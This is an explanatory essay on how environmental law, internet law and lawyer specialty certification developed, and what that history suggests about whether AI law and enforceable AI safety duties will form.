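# How new legal specialties formed around past technologies, and what that predicts for AI

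## What counts as a legal field, a specialty and an enforceable duty

A legal field is a body of law whose problems share legally important features that other areas lack, so it makes sense to treat them together. Contract, property and criminal law are old fields, while environmental, privacy, internet and biotechnology law are newer and grew up around new technologies or the harm that came with them. A specialty is a field that some lawyers make their living practising. Nobody yet knows whether artificial intelligence (AI) will get its own field and specialty, or how soon the companies that build it will owe safety duties that a court or regulator will enforce. The law's response to earlier technologies is the nearest thing to evidence on these questions.

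Even good lawyers have misjudged a field in its first years. In an essay on the University of Virginia School of Law's website, Jonathan Cannon recalls telling his stepfather, a judge on the Maryland Court of Appeals, in the early 1970s that he wanted to go to law school to study environmental law. The judge thought this was silly because environmental law was not a separate field and never would be. In his view, a student could study the environmental applications of administrative law, the law of how government agencies act. Cannon went anyway and took the few environmental law courses available. According to the school's profile of him, he became the first full-time associate at an environmental law firm, later served as general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, and then held a chair in environmental law.

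Cannon concludes that his stepfather was wrong "in a way", and that qualification is fair. Most of the law Cannon practised comes from statutes passed between the late 1960s and 1990, which agencies carry out, so much of his work was administrative law. But the judge was wrong to think that a field needs tools of its own.

### When an area of law is a field

Todd Aagaard, a law professor at Villanova University, proposed a test for such cases in *Environmental Law as a Legal Field* (2009). He argues that the label matters because law works through categories. American courts used to treat the lease of a flat under property law. In the 1970s some began to treat it as a contract, and new obligations followed. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 1970 that a city lease includes a promise that the flat is fit to live in. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in 1977 that a landlord who sues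 a defaulting tenant for rent must first have tried to limit the loss.

There are many ways to sort the law. An injury at work could fall under tort (the law of civil wrongs), labour law, criminal law or occupational safety law. For Aagaard, a category deserves to be called a field if its situations share a pattern that is both common and distinctive. A shared fact counts as common only if it changes how the law applies. To be distinctive, the features must be special to the field as a set, though any one of them may appear elsewhere. Labour law and contract law overlap because a job is a contract, but they are still separate fields.

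Aagaard looks for the pattern in four dimensions of an area of law: its factual context, the policy tradeoffs those facts force on lawmakers, the values and interests lawmakers apply to resolve the tradeoffs, and the resulting legal rules, or doctrine. In his example, water could either irrigate farms or keep fish alive, and that tradeoff shapes the law only if lawmakers care at least a little about both. A pattern in any one of the four dimensions can hold a field together.

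The standard example of a topic that fails to form a legal field is the "law of the horse", an old joke among law professors. A course with that name would cover contracts to buy a horse, ownership of a horse, and injuries by a horse. The horse makes no legal difference, because the ordinary rules on sales cover the contracts and the rules on injuries would apply equally to a dog. Judge Frank Easterbrook used the joke in 1996 to argue against the idea of a law of cyberspace.

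On Aagaard's account, environmental law counts as a legal field because two facts occur together there and hardly anywhere else. Its problems concern physical resources that are in important ways public, such as air, rivers, wildlife and government land, and people's uses of those resources constantly affect one another, often at a distance and after a delay. The typical tradeoff is therefore a conflict between uses, as when some people want clean air and others want to burn coal for electricity. Lawmakers approach these conflicts with a mix of values that includes environmentalism, support for traditional ways of exploiting resources, and dislike of regulation.

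Workplace safety law helps show what "distinctive" means here. Regulators limit mercury both in the air inside a factory and in the emissions from its chimney. The metal is the same and the hazard is much the same, but the worker has a contract with the polluter, unlike the neighbour. Aagaard expects that difference to affect the rules.

Aagaard finds no pattern in the fourth dimension, doctrine, and no core principles that unify the rules of environmental law. Dan Tarlock, a senior scholar of the subject, found that lack alarming. He argued in 2004 that "real law" needs a set of distinctive, fundamental principles, and that without them environmental law could dissolve back into the general law whenever public support ebbed. He proposed five candidates, including one that polluters must keep upgrading their technology. Aagaard replies that every candidate needs exceptions (a plant that has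 just paid for the best equipment must get a reprieve) and that the field consists of the balance between rule and exception. This seems right as a description of existing law, but it does not quite answer Tarlock's worry about whether the field would last.

Aagaard acknowledges another limit of his test. It deliberately leaves out institutions, meaning who makes the rules and with what regulatory tools. It can therefore explain why environmental law is a field, but not why it became one around 1970 or who did the work. He allows that theory may develop before law. In a footnote, he remarks that cyberlaw could not exist without cyberspace, but that scholars could have worked out a framework for it before there were any rules.

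### How American lawyers become recognised specialists

Law firms do not organise themselves by Aagaard's test. Some keep a chemical practice group, whose lawyers know the industry's technology and the rules it faces, even though those rules have little in common except the client. Conversely, practitioners do not specialise in remedies, although it is a legal field. It covers what a court can order once somebody has broken a rule. Aagaard, drawing on a history by the law professor Douglas Laycock, notes that academics had to develop the subject alone.

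The evidence for a specialty has to come from what lawyers do. It includes professional markers with identifiable dates: the first casebook (the collection of cases from which American students learn a subject), a regular course, a professional association, a practice group in a law firm, and certification by a state bar or an accredited body. The markers reinforce one another, because lawyers who organise their practice around a category create demand for manuals, conferences, research and courses in it. Certification is the least reliable guide to how mature a field is, although it looks the most official, because it came out of a long dispute over advertising by lawyers.

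American lawyers specialised long before anyone certified them. *Specialist Certification for Lawyers* (Kilpatrick, 1997) begins its history in 1921, when Alfred Reed reported in a study for the Carnegie Foundation that lawyers already concentrated on particular clients and needs, and suggested that the profession formally recognise this. The profession rejected the idea because it officially held that anyone admitted to the bar could do any legal work. The American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national body, considered schemes to regulate specialists in the 1950s and again in 1961, but internal opposition stopped both. Rural lawyers and sole practitioners feared losing business, and many lawyers thought specialists would want to advertise, which they considered undignified. Even so, two-thirds of the lawyers who answered a California survey in 1969 called themselves specialists.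 In Illinois in 1975, 48% claimed a specialty and another 51% said they were general practitioners with at least one specialty.

The ABA's 1969 model code barred lawyers from presenting themselves as specialists outside patent, trademark and admiralty (shipping) law unless a state authority had certified them, as Brumbaugh recounts in *Certification from a national perspective*. A model code has no force until a state adopts it, but according to Rapoport Law's *Board Certifications for Attorneys* (2023), most states had such a ban, and the ABA kept recommending one until August 1992.

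California created the first official way round the ban in 1972, when its supreme court approved a pilot programme in criminal law, taxation and workers' compensation. Applicants needed years of practice and substantial work in the area, and they had to pass a written exam. New Mexico followed in 1973 with a much simpler scheme. A lawyer who swore that at least 60% of their practice over the previous five years was in one of 38 listed areas could say so in the Yellow Pages and on a letterhead. There was no exam, because the New Mexico bar doubted that it could measure competence.

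Two Supreme Court decisions then made certification more commercially valuable to lawyers. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona*, the Court held in 1977 that advertising by lawyers is commercial speech protected by the First Amendment, so Arizona could not punish two lawyers for truthfully advertising routine services in a newspaper. Until then, Kilpatrick observes, certified specialists had gained little beyond personal satisfaction. Lawyers were slow to start advertising, with 3% doing so in 1978 and 32% in 1986.

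The other decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Peel v. Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission of Illinois* (1990). Gary Peel, an Illinois trial lawyer, stated on his letterhead that the National Board of Trial Advocacy, a private organisation, had certified him as a civil trial specialist. The board's requirements were demanding, including at least 15 complete trials as lead counsel and a day-long exam. Illinois censured him because its rules forbade lawyers to call themselves "certified" or "specialist". The Court ruled for Peel, five to four. His statement was true and anyone could check it, and the state already allowed titles such as "Proctor in Admiralty" that were as likely to confuse a client.

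Private certificates were now worth advertising, so someone had to check which ones were sound. In 1992, eleven state bars asked the ABA to do this, and in 1993 it adopted voluntary standards for accrediting the organisations that certify lawyers (Parks, 2017, *Specialty Certification*). Some states run their own certification boards, usually under the state's highest court, while others, including Ohio, vet outside programmes. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Standards for Accreditation of Specialty Certification Programs for Lawyers* require a certifying organisation to show that its lawyers have "an enhanced level of skill and expertise" and substantial involvement in the area.

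These bodies decide whether a lawyer may truthfully claim a title, not whether an area of law is coherent, and whether a title exists can depend on much besides coherence. The ABA's model plan required state boards to fund themselves from application fees, and most state plans did the same, which must disadvantage areas with few practitioners. When Kilpatrick wrote, Arkansas certified specialists only in tax, although it also had criminal law. As of 1995, 29 states had no provision for recognising specialists.

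Persistence also helps. Members of the National College for DUI Defense (NCDD), lawyers who defend people accused of drunk driving, first had to persuade the ABA that their work was a specialty distinct from criminal defence. They succeeded, after a process that the NCDD's *The ABA's Concise Guide to Lawyer Specialty Certification* calls onerous. Their claim would be harder to make under Aagaard's test, since drunk driving is a crime like others and mostly the facts are distinctive. Privacy law, a far broader subject, was approved more narrowly. The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals that offers the certificate for privacy specialists, reports that ABA delegates took the voice vote on it twice before the chair decided that the ayes had it.

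### When a duty can be enforced

The growth of legal duties should be measured separately, because a field can have professors, conferences and certified practitioners while the companies it concerns owe very little. Here, an AI safety duty is a binding legal duty on those who build or deploy AI, meant to prevent serious harm from the systems. "Binding" excludes soft law, which consists of guidelines, codes and pledges that no court will enforce directly. The ABA's model code, for example, was soft law until a state adopted it.

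Binding duties can be procedural or substantive. A procedural duty requires a company to publish, report, assess or submit to an audit, but sets no limit on the risk itself. A substantive duty requires it to meet a standard, or not to build or release something that fails the standard. For example, a rule that a restaurant must cook chicken to a certain temperature is substantive, while a rule that the cook must write the temperature down is procedural. A restaurant can follow the second rule and still undercook the chicken, but the record is useful because without it an inspector might never find out.

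Enforceability has four stages: enacted, in force, enforced at least once, and settled. Suppose a state health department adopts the temperature rule in March, with effect from the following January. The rule is enacted in March, and a careful owner will buy thermometers before January, but nobody can be fined under the rule until it comes into force. It is first enforced when an inspector penalises a kitchen for breaking it, which may take a month or ten years. People may still disagree about whether the thermometer goes into the breast or the thigh, or whether one undercooked bird in a hundred is a breach. The rule is settled once the department or a court has said what compliance requires on points like these. Guidance can come before the first penalty, so a rule may be settled before it is enforced.

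A rule may also look quite different once it is settled. Illinois's ban on lawyers calling themselves specialists was in force when the state's disciplinary commission filed its complaint against Peel in 1987, and his censure enforced it. Three years later the Supreme Court settled how far the ban could reach and left little of it. A lawyer could then advise a client fairly exactly that a state may not forbid a truthful claim of certification by a reputable body. The state may still screen certifying organisations, or perhaps require a disclaimer, and it need not allow claims of certification by a sham organisation.

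A duty crystallises when it has passed the last two stages, meaning that somebody has enforced it and regulators or courts have said what it requires. In practice, a lawyer can then tell a client what the duty demands and what the consequences of a breach are. By that measure, a statute that carries fines in the millions has not crystallised if no regulator has ever brought a case under it, while a minor food rule may crystallise within a year.

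## The view that general law is enough, and the history of internet law

General law means the rules that apply whatever the technology, such as contract, negligence, product liability and consumer protection. Some lawyers think a new technology rarely needs anything else. They argue that courts can apply the old rules to the new facts, and that a separate field mostly adds the risk of writing bad rules too early. If these lawyers are right, AI safety duties will emerge slowly from ordinary lawsuits, and special statutes will do more harm than good. The argument became famous in a dispute over the internet, for which Congress chose to write special rules.

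### The sceptics' case

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, spoke there in 1996 at a conference on the law of cyberspace. He recalled that a former dean had been proud that the law school offered no course in "the law of the horse". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) argued that such a course would be shallow and miss the principles behind the cases. A student who read every case about kicking horses would still not know the law of torts. Even a future horse trader would do better to study property, torts and commercial law, with a few horse cases alongside others about "cucumbers, cats, coal, and cribs".

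People usually quote Easterbrook's lecture for what it says about teaching, but its other theme, error, bears more directly on AI. He admitted that he knew little about cyberspace and expected what he did know to be out of date in five years, if not five months. He thought lawmakers were no better placed, since they had not yet settled the law for the photocopier. The rules on how far researchers may copy journal articles were so vague that nobody could give a general answer, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on the question. Mistakes in legislation are common, he said, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward".

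Easterbrook, the best-known critic of internet law, advised doing very little, but even he found a gap in existing law. He wanted clearer rules, new property rights where none existed, and standard ways of striking bargains, because people can then trade their way around a lawmaker's mistake. One of his examples was domain names, the addresses of websites. They went to whoever claimed them first, so a voter looking for President Clinton's re-election campaign could land on a page that mocked it. Easterbrook wanted proper property rights in these names, and in 1999 Congress passed a statute against registering others' trademarks as addresses in bad faith.

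Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000) turned the complaint about courses into a theory of how law relates to technology. Sommer argued that law regulates what people do and seldom regulates a technology directly. People do not sort their activities by the machines they use. The car accident is the standard tort case, for example, but tort law is not the law of the car. He also gave a deliberately silly example, the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney invented in 1793, when slavery was becoming unprofitable. The gin made slavery profitable again and so influenced commercial law, family law and, after the Civil War, three amendments to the Constitution, but nobody calls the result the law of the cotton gin.

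Sommer treats oil and gas law, an apparent counterexample, as property law complicated by the fact that oil seeps across boundaries and most estates are smaller than the pools beneath them. If estates were large enough, courts could deal with the seepage under the usual rules about neighbours. Aagaard's test similarly looks for facts that change how the law applies, and under either test a new technology alone is not enough to create a legal field.

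Sommer accepts that an industry can support a specialty. Entertainment lawyers combine employment, copyright and tax law because their clients need all three, and he calls this a legal practice rather than a body of doctrine. He adds that horse law is a viable practice in Kentucky. So lawyers could make a living from AI law even if the sceptics are right that general law is enough.

Sommer thought the label "cyberlaw" could do real damage, because people who believe in it are tempted to legislate for a future they have only imagined. Such predictions can be wrong, as when people in the 1950s expected nuclear power to be too cheap to meter. An internet company that guesses wrong goes bankrupt, but a bad law tends to stay in place. Sommer preferred the way American law handled wire transfers. Banks had been sending money by cable for more than a century when the drafters of the Uniform Commercial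 Code, a model statute for the states, wrote rules for it in 1989, and those rules have been very successful. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting such a long wait for a safety rule.

In January 2026, Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, extended the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, which relies on the history of the elevator. After Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854, courts handled elevator accidents under ordinary negligence law, which required builders to use sound materials and take due care. Legislatures then added detailed statutes, such as a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But other statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, and Dickinson does not show that lawsuits alone would have put these in every building.

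He applies the general rules to AI one by one. Defamation law already covers a company whose language model makes a false and damaging statement about somebody, because it has never required that a person compose the words. In 1983, a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI company would be liable if the falsehood came from a defective design, or if the company learned of it and kept publishing it.

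For self-driving cars, product liability law covers flawed designs, and negligence law covers careless drivers. Dickinson concedes that both are harder to apply when nobody can say why a system failed, for example if a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. Courts could then use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets them presume carelessness in the kinds of accidents that rarely happen without it. Or they could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

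Dickinson supports this with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Good rules depend on facts about particular people and places that no legislature can collect, so early statutes turn guesses into law, and organised industries shape those guesses. This is a serious objection to detailed rules but a weaker defence of the common law (the law that judges make case by case), because some of Dickinson's own tools came from legislators. For manipulative website designs, he relies partly on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Most of his remedies also start only after somebody is hurt, whereas an AI safety duty is meant to prevent the harm.

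### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, then Easterbrook's colleague at Chicago, heard the 1996 talk. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes the awkward silence and polite applause that followed. Lessig accepted Easterbrook's standard that a course should illuminate the whole of the law, and argued that the law of cyberspace meets it.

Lessig starts from the fact that law, social norms, market prices and the way places are built all constrain people. A driver on a village street may slow down because of the fine for speeding, the neighbours' disapproval, the price of petrol or a speed bump. Online, software, which Lessig calls code, works like the speed bump. A website that requires a password, for example, keeps strangers out more reliably than a rule against entering.

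Law can also act through the other constraints. A council that wants slower traffic can send police officers to the street or build a speed bump. Rebuilding physical things is slow and expensive, so lawyers can mostly ignore this option, but programmers can change an online service far more easily. The choice between commanding people directly and redesigning what they use is therefore much more visible in cyberspace, though Lessig thinks it exists everywhere.

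That choice also involves values, as Lessig shows with the problem of keeping pornography from children. A shop assistant can usually see that a customer is twelve, but a website operator in the 1990s could not. A government could make every site check the identity of every adult, or it could encourage browsers that signal to sites when the user is a child. Both might protect children equally well, but the first would take away adults' anonymity.

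Lessig concludes from such cases that regulators should prefer the tool that does the least collateral harm. He sees a transparency problem too, since people may not notice a rule built into software or know who put it there. The design of the network also limits how far any government can reach.

Lessig says that not every specialised subject would teach this, and that he is not defending horse law. I think this is a good answer on teaching, but it barely addresses Easterbrook's worry about error. If programmers can change a service in days, legislators are even more likely to regulate something that no longer exists. Lessig also did not need to show that anyone owed anyone a new duty, because his subject was how regulation works.

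### How two lawsuits led Congress to grant immunity

Congress was already writing internet law when Easterbrook spoke, because of a problem in defamation law. Until then, as *Section 230* (Dickinson, 2025) describes, courts had adapted defamation law to new media largely on their own. Under the old rule, anyone who repeated a defamatory statement was as liable as the person who first made it. That became unworkable once newspapers printed stories that agencies such as the Associated Press sent by telegraph. A leading Florida decision of 1933 held that a newspaper was liable for a false agency story only if it had been careless in reprinting it. Other courts followed, and later extended the principle to radio and television. Bookshops and libraries had similar protection, and were liable only for material they knew or had reason to know was defamatory.

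The first major internet case fitted this pattern. CompuServe, an early online service, gave its subscribers access to another company's newsletter, Rumorville. Rumorville called a rival a "start-up scam", and the rival's developer, Cubby, sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's author. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, and rejected the claim against it because it had no reason to know of the statements.

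In May 1995 a New York trial court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An anonymous user of a Prodigy message board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and screened out offensive posts. The court reasoned that Prodigy had therefore acted as a publisher and was liable for its users' posts even if it didn't know about them.

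Together, the decisions gave online services a reason not to moderate their message boards, because a service that removed some bad posts was liable for all the rest, while one that removed nothing was safe. Hardly anyone wanted this incentive. Two courts created it, without any legislature, by applying general law to new facts, each with a plausible analogy.

Congress was then worried about children and online pornography. Senator James Exon had introduced the Communications Decency Act in February 1995 to make it a crime to knowingly show minors indecent material online, according to the digital rights group EFF. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden feared that the Prodigy decision would discourage services from removing such material. Lawfare reports that they introduced their own bill on June 30, 1995, a little over a month after the ruling.

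Cox and Wyden's bill became Section 230 of the Communications Act. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, and a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or anything the service wrote itself. Congress included the bill and Exon's in a much larger telecommunications law, which President Clinton signed on February 8, 1996, less than nine months after the Prodigy decision.

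Accounts of the immunity's purpose differ. Dickinson sees it as an incentive that complemented the penalties in Exon's bill, because both were meant to keep indecent material from children. Cox, in *Section 230*, says that he and Wyden wrote their bill in opposition to Exon's. In June 1997 the Supreme Court held in *Reno v. ACLU* that the ban on indecent material violated the First Amendment, since it also suppressed speech that adults had a right to exchange. The decision removed the duty the law had imposed on websites but left their immunity from liability in place.

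The courts then broadened the immunity. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a prankster on America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that joked about the victims, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a stream of abusive calls and complained to AOL, but new posts kept appearing. He sued AOL for responding too slowly. Under the rule in *Cubby* he would have had a case, because AOL knew about the posts. In *Zeran v. AOL* (November 1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL anyway. The judges feared that if a complaint were enough to make services liable, they would delete whatever anybody complained about.

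Dickinson regards this as one of three steps by which courts widened the statute. They also protected services that made no effort to remove offensive material, and they applied the immunity to claims unrelated to publishing. He considers each step defensible on the text but not inevitable. By this report's measure, the law settled quickly. Twenty-one months after the statute was signed, a lawyer could tell an online service with some confidence that it usually owed nothing to the victim of a user's lie.

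Congress did impose some duties in the same period. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998, a service that hosts users' files can avoid damages for their copyright infringements if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material once the owner notifies it. This gave copyright owners a rule close to the one the appeals court had refused Zeran. They were also much better organised than the victims of defamation, which fits Easterbrook's remark that interest groups dominate legislation. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, also passed in October 1998, requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce it from April 2000 and began bringing cases within about a year.

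### Courses, casebooks and centres

Meanwhile, internet law became a common law school subject in about 15 years. *Teaching Cyberlaw* (Goldman, 2008) dates the first courses on the law of computer networks to about 1993–94, and counts perhaps half a dozen the following year and about two dozen in 1995–96. In 1999, 34 of the 69 law schools that answered a survey offered such a course, and by 2008 between half and two-thirds of American law schools did so regularly.

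The first teachers had no casebook. An early syllabus on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center assigned economics, social theory, magazine articles and William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Goldman, then named Schlachter, taught his first course in spring 1996. In *1996 Cyberspace Law Class Syllabus*, he assured students that they needed no online experience (Schlachter, 1996). By 2008 he no longer used any of the 1996 materials. *Software and Internet Law*, an early casebook, went to the publisher in October 1999 for publication the following March, and needed a website of updates before it came out. Goldman's 2008 bibliography lists a dozen cyberlaw casebooks.

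Research centres followed the courses. Harvard founded its centre in the late 1990s, and Stanford opened its Center for Internet and Society in 2000. Practising lawyers already had the Computer Law Association, which dates from 1971 and later became the International Technology Law Association.

The boom did not last in its original form. Kerr (2005), in *Brief History of Cyberlaw*, recalls that when he looked for a teaching post in 2000, most law schools felt they needed a cyberlaw scholar. He attributes this demand to rising internet stocks and to the feeling that going online meant entering a separate place, which might need its own law. Broadband then made the internet part of ordinary life. By 2005, Kerr writes, the typical course was a "grab bag" of questions in copyright, free speech and jurisdiction, where the internet had changed the facts to which existing rules applied.

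One reader of Kerr's post reported that Rob Merges, a law professor, had found the same pattern in old course catalogues, with schools first teaching subjects such as atomic energy law separately and later folding them into traditional classes. Another reader thought something would be lost, because copyright, antitrust, privacy and free speech law might all end up governing search engines, and a specialist in one could easily miss the others.

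### What each side can claim

The sceptics can cite *Cubby*, which a court decided sensibly using legal rules older than the computer. They can also argue that the Prodigy ruling was one trial judge's mistake, which higher courts would have corrected. In 1999 New York's highest court did refuse to treat Prodigy as the publisher of messages that an impostor had sent, relying on common law rather than Section 230.

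The statute also supports their warning about early legislation. Dickinson argues that Congress wrote it for an internet of authors, carriers and readers. Courts then had to apply it to shopping sites and dating apps, which do not fit those categories. The legislators who wrote it reject this criticism. In *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, Goldman quotes their 2020 reply that they were not protecting an infant industry, but recognising that no website could monitor everything its users post. That reason has become stronger as the number of internet users has grown, from about 40 million in 1996 to at least five billion by 2025, according to EFF. But the number of posts is a better reason to excuse a site from checking each one in advance than to let it ignore a harmful post that it knows about.

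The view that general law is enough did a poor job of predicting how internet law would develop. Goldman grants that it was fairly accurate in 1996, when judges were making nearly all internet law from old doctrines. But legislators then passed many special statutes, some of which contradict the general rules, so a lawyer who knew only those rules would have given clients bad advice. Dickinson himself says the urge to legislate about new technology is almost impossible to resist, so special statutes may come to govern AI even if general law would be good enough.

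Neither Easterbrook nor Lessig predicted that internet law would flourish as a specialty while its central statute, Section 230, removed liability. Lawyers had contracts, copyright disputes and domain names to work on, and Section 230 gave them a defence to argue. Growth in AI law courses or practice groups is therefore poor evidence that AI companies face more liability than they used to.

We can't tell from the internet how well general law would have worked on its own, because Section 230 stopped many of the cases before courts could decide what a careful online service does. Claims about app design have only recently begun to get past Section 230. A Georgia appeals court in 2018 and a federal one in 2021 let families sue over a Snapchat feature that allegedly encouraged reckless driving. People are now suing AI companies under general law too, and unless Congress steps in as it did in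 1996, those cases will test general law in a way that internet cases never did.

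## The view that fields form when harm outgrows old law, and the history of environmental law

Easterbrook and Sommer held that old rules usually stretch far enough to cover a new technology. In *Climate Change Meets the Law of the Horse* (2013), J.B. Ruhl and James Salzman, two American professors of environmental law, agree, and add that novelty alone does not justify a new field. But they think a problem can also grow so far beyond what the rules were designed to handle that lawyers have to replace them. In their account, environmental law began this way in about 1970. If they are right, the thing to watch with AI is whether existing law starts to fail.

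### The conditions a law takes for granted

The model comes from water engineering. A city that builds a reservoir has to guess how wet and how dry the coming decades will be. Engineers have generally assumed that rainfall and river flow will keep varying within the same limits as before, but climate change undermines this assumption, which they call stationarity. In 2010 Seattle was planning to spend a quarter of a billion dollars on storm drains meant to last 75 years, and the city's meteorologist told the planners he couldn't say how wide the pipes should be.

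Ruhl and Salzman argue that every field of law takes some range of conditions for granted. These conditions can be social as well as natural. Family law relied on settled ideas about what a family is and about women's roles, and when those ideas changed, the rules on adoption and alimony changed too.

They use what they call a Stationarity Assessment to predict whether a new field will form. They first identify the range of natural, social and economic conditions that an existing field assumes. Then they estimate how far some change will push conditions outside that range. Finally, they ask whether lawyers would have to alter or abandon the parts of the field that depend on that range. They admit that this is a simple model of a complex process.

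Coastal property law is a field under strain. Traditionally, an owner's boundary moves with the shoreline when the sea shifts it gradually, but not when a storm shifts it overnight. Courts developed these rules while the sea level barely changed. If the sea rises by a foot or more, Ruhl and Salzman find it plausible that the rules would still work, that they would need changes, or that they would stop working altogether. Criminal law isn't under the same strain, because rigging the bids for a sea wall is the same crime as rigging the bids for a subway.

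They also give three reasons for wanting a separate field. One is to make a political statement. Early advocates of environmental law and, later, of sexual orientation law wrote textbooks, which made their causes look like established subjects and gave law schools something to teach. Another is efficiency. A field can gather technical knowledge that few lawyers have, as food and drug law does, or bring together one industry's contracts, injuries and insurance, as sports law does. The third is effectiveness, when the existing mixture of rules is inadequate.

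Only the third purpose follows from the three-step model. A movement can write a textbook while the old law still works well, so a field may also form for political or commercial reasons.

### What nuisance law could do about pollution

Before the 1970s, Americans who suffered from pollution mostly relied on the law of nuisance, which protects people from neighbours whose use of land unreasonably interferes with their own. Ruhl and Salzman think this worked while pollution was local, its cause was obvious and the remedy was simple. By the late 1960s, a typical pollution problem had many sources and many victims, and scientists disagreed about its effects.

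Their main example is *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided on March 4, 1970. Atlantic Cement had opened a large plant near Albany in 1962. Dirt, smoke and vibration from the plant damaged nearby land, and seven neighbours sued. The trial court agreed that the plant was a nuisance and put their total permanent losses at $185,000. The neighbours wanted an injunction, an order to stop the nuisance, but the judge refused. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there.

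Under New York's existing rule, the neighbours were entitled to an injunction. In 1913 the same court had upheld an order against a pulp mill that polluted a farmer's stream, refusing to weigh the mill's cost of more than a million dollars against the farmer's small loss. Applied literally, that rule would have closed the cement plant at once, which every judge wanted to avoid.

The court could have ordered the plant to stop but delayed the order, for example by 18 months, so that the company could look for a cleaner process. The majority rejected this. Every cement works had the same problem, so a solution depended on research by the whole industry, and nobody could promise one within 18 months. If none appeared, the company would ask for more time, and a court would find it hard to close one plant for failing to do what no other plant had done. Meanwhile, the threat of closure would pressure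 the company to buy off the neighbours.

The majority instead granted an injunction that would lapse once the company had paid for all the neighbours' losses, past and future. After that, neither the neighbours nor later buyers of their land could sue over the dust again. The judges thought the risk of such payments would encourage cement companies to do the research.

Judge Jasen, the only dissenter, replied that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong". He thought that a company that had paid once would have no further reason to clean up, and he would have given this one 18 months to do so. He also pointed out that fine dust endangered the general public as well as the seven landowners. Jasen seems to be right about this plant's incentives, since a lump sum costs the same however much dust follows, and the majority's argument works only for companies that nobody has sued yet.

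The majority declined to attempt more because controlling air pollution would take technical research, a careful balance between economic cost and public health, a great deal of public money, and regional and interstate rules. It said a court should not try to do all this "as a by-product of private litigation".

Ruhl and Salzman read this passage as a loud message that the law needed transforming. They also say that the court called nuisance suits "grossly inadequate" for modern pollution, but those words are not in the opinion, and their footnote cites a casebook for them. The opinion is more modest. Nuisance law worked in one sense, because the company was liable and had to compensate everyone who sued, but it did nothing for the people who breathed the dust and did not sue. The judges were also partly responsible for its weakness, since they gave up their strongest remedy in the same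 decision. Congress had already passed an air quality law in 1967 and a general environmental statute a few weeks before the ruling, so *Boomer* did not prompt it to act.

### Lawyers who set out to build a field

Administrative law, like nuisance law, was an obstacle for conservationists, who were alarmed by the dams, roads and power stations that government agencies built or licensed. Agencies had wide discretion, and courts would generally hear only people whose own legal rights or interests were at stake, so someone who only admired the view had no case.

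The Federal Power Commission licensed the power company Con Edison to build a pumped-storage power station at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River, and a citizens' group, the Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference, sued. In *Scenic Hudson v. Federal Power Commission* (1965), a federal appeals court let the group sue to protect the scenery and sent the licence back because the commission had not properly considered the damage or the alternatives. *Present and Active at the Creation* (Tarlock, 2014) calls this the first time a court reversed an agency for such a reason. Con Edison gave up the project in 1980.

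Tarlock's *Environmental Law* (2010) argues that the court in *Scenic Hudson* created a new duty. The statute, which was decades old, at best allowed the commission to consider beauty, and the court required it to. This counts against treating the case as a victory for general law, as a sceptic could because the judges applied an existing statute. Environmental lawyers copied the civil rights movement, which had gone to court when politicians would not listen. Existing law gave the lawyers almost nothing to work with, so they had to persuade judges that new duties were merely applications of old rules. Tarlock calls this a fiction, and it was very successful.

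In September 1969, two conservation organisations brought lawyers, academics and congressional aides together at Airlie House in Virginia to plan what to do next. Oil from a blown-out well had fouled the coast at Santa Barbara, California, that January, and the first session discussed how lawyers might have prevented it. Tarlock recalls that Joseph Sax, the young law professor who moderated, asked the participants to treat it as a strategy meeting. Sax wanted to know when a lawyer should step in, what scientific evidence the case would need, and what a lawsuit would achieve for the money. He thought lawsuits could legitimately influence politics but did not expect them to replace it.

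The Environmental Law Institute's *A Group Launches a Law Movement* (2019) summarises the *New York Times* report on the meeting. The lawyers complained that the law was designed for offences by one individual against another, and that it accepted public inconvenience for the sake of private business. Plaintiffs had to prove their case, while companies quickly hired all the expert witnesses. Victor Yannacone, a lawyer who had fought the pesticide DDT, told the meeting, "We have to invent causes of action."

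Tarlock, who has written about the conference as one of the field's founding moments, says that a small group of lawyers and academics consciously created environmental law, whereas almost all other areas of law evolved over time. Richard Lazarus, a law professor whose history *The Making of Environmental Law* appeared in 2004, agrees that it was deliberate. But he found that people at the earliest meetings resisted any attempt to define environmental law and suspected that there might be nothing unique about it. They had the same doubts as Cannon's stepfather, but went ahead with creating the field.

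Lazarus also dates the name to 1969. The *Times* put "environmental law" in quotation marks when it wrote about the Airlie House conference, and Legal Planet's *When We Found the Right Words* (2011) reports that a search of a law journal database found no use of the phrase before 1970. Yannalaw's *“Environmental” law*, a page on Yannacone's own website, claims that newspapers were already using the phrase in June 1966, when they covered a lawsuit against a Long Island mosquito control commission that sprayed DDT. Yannacone may well be right about the newspapers, but few lawyers used the name until the conference.

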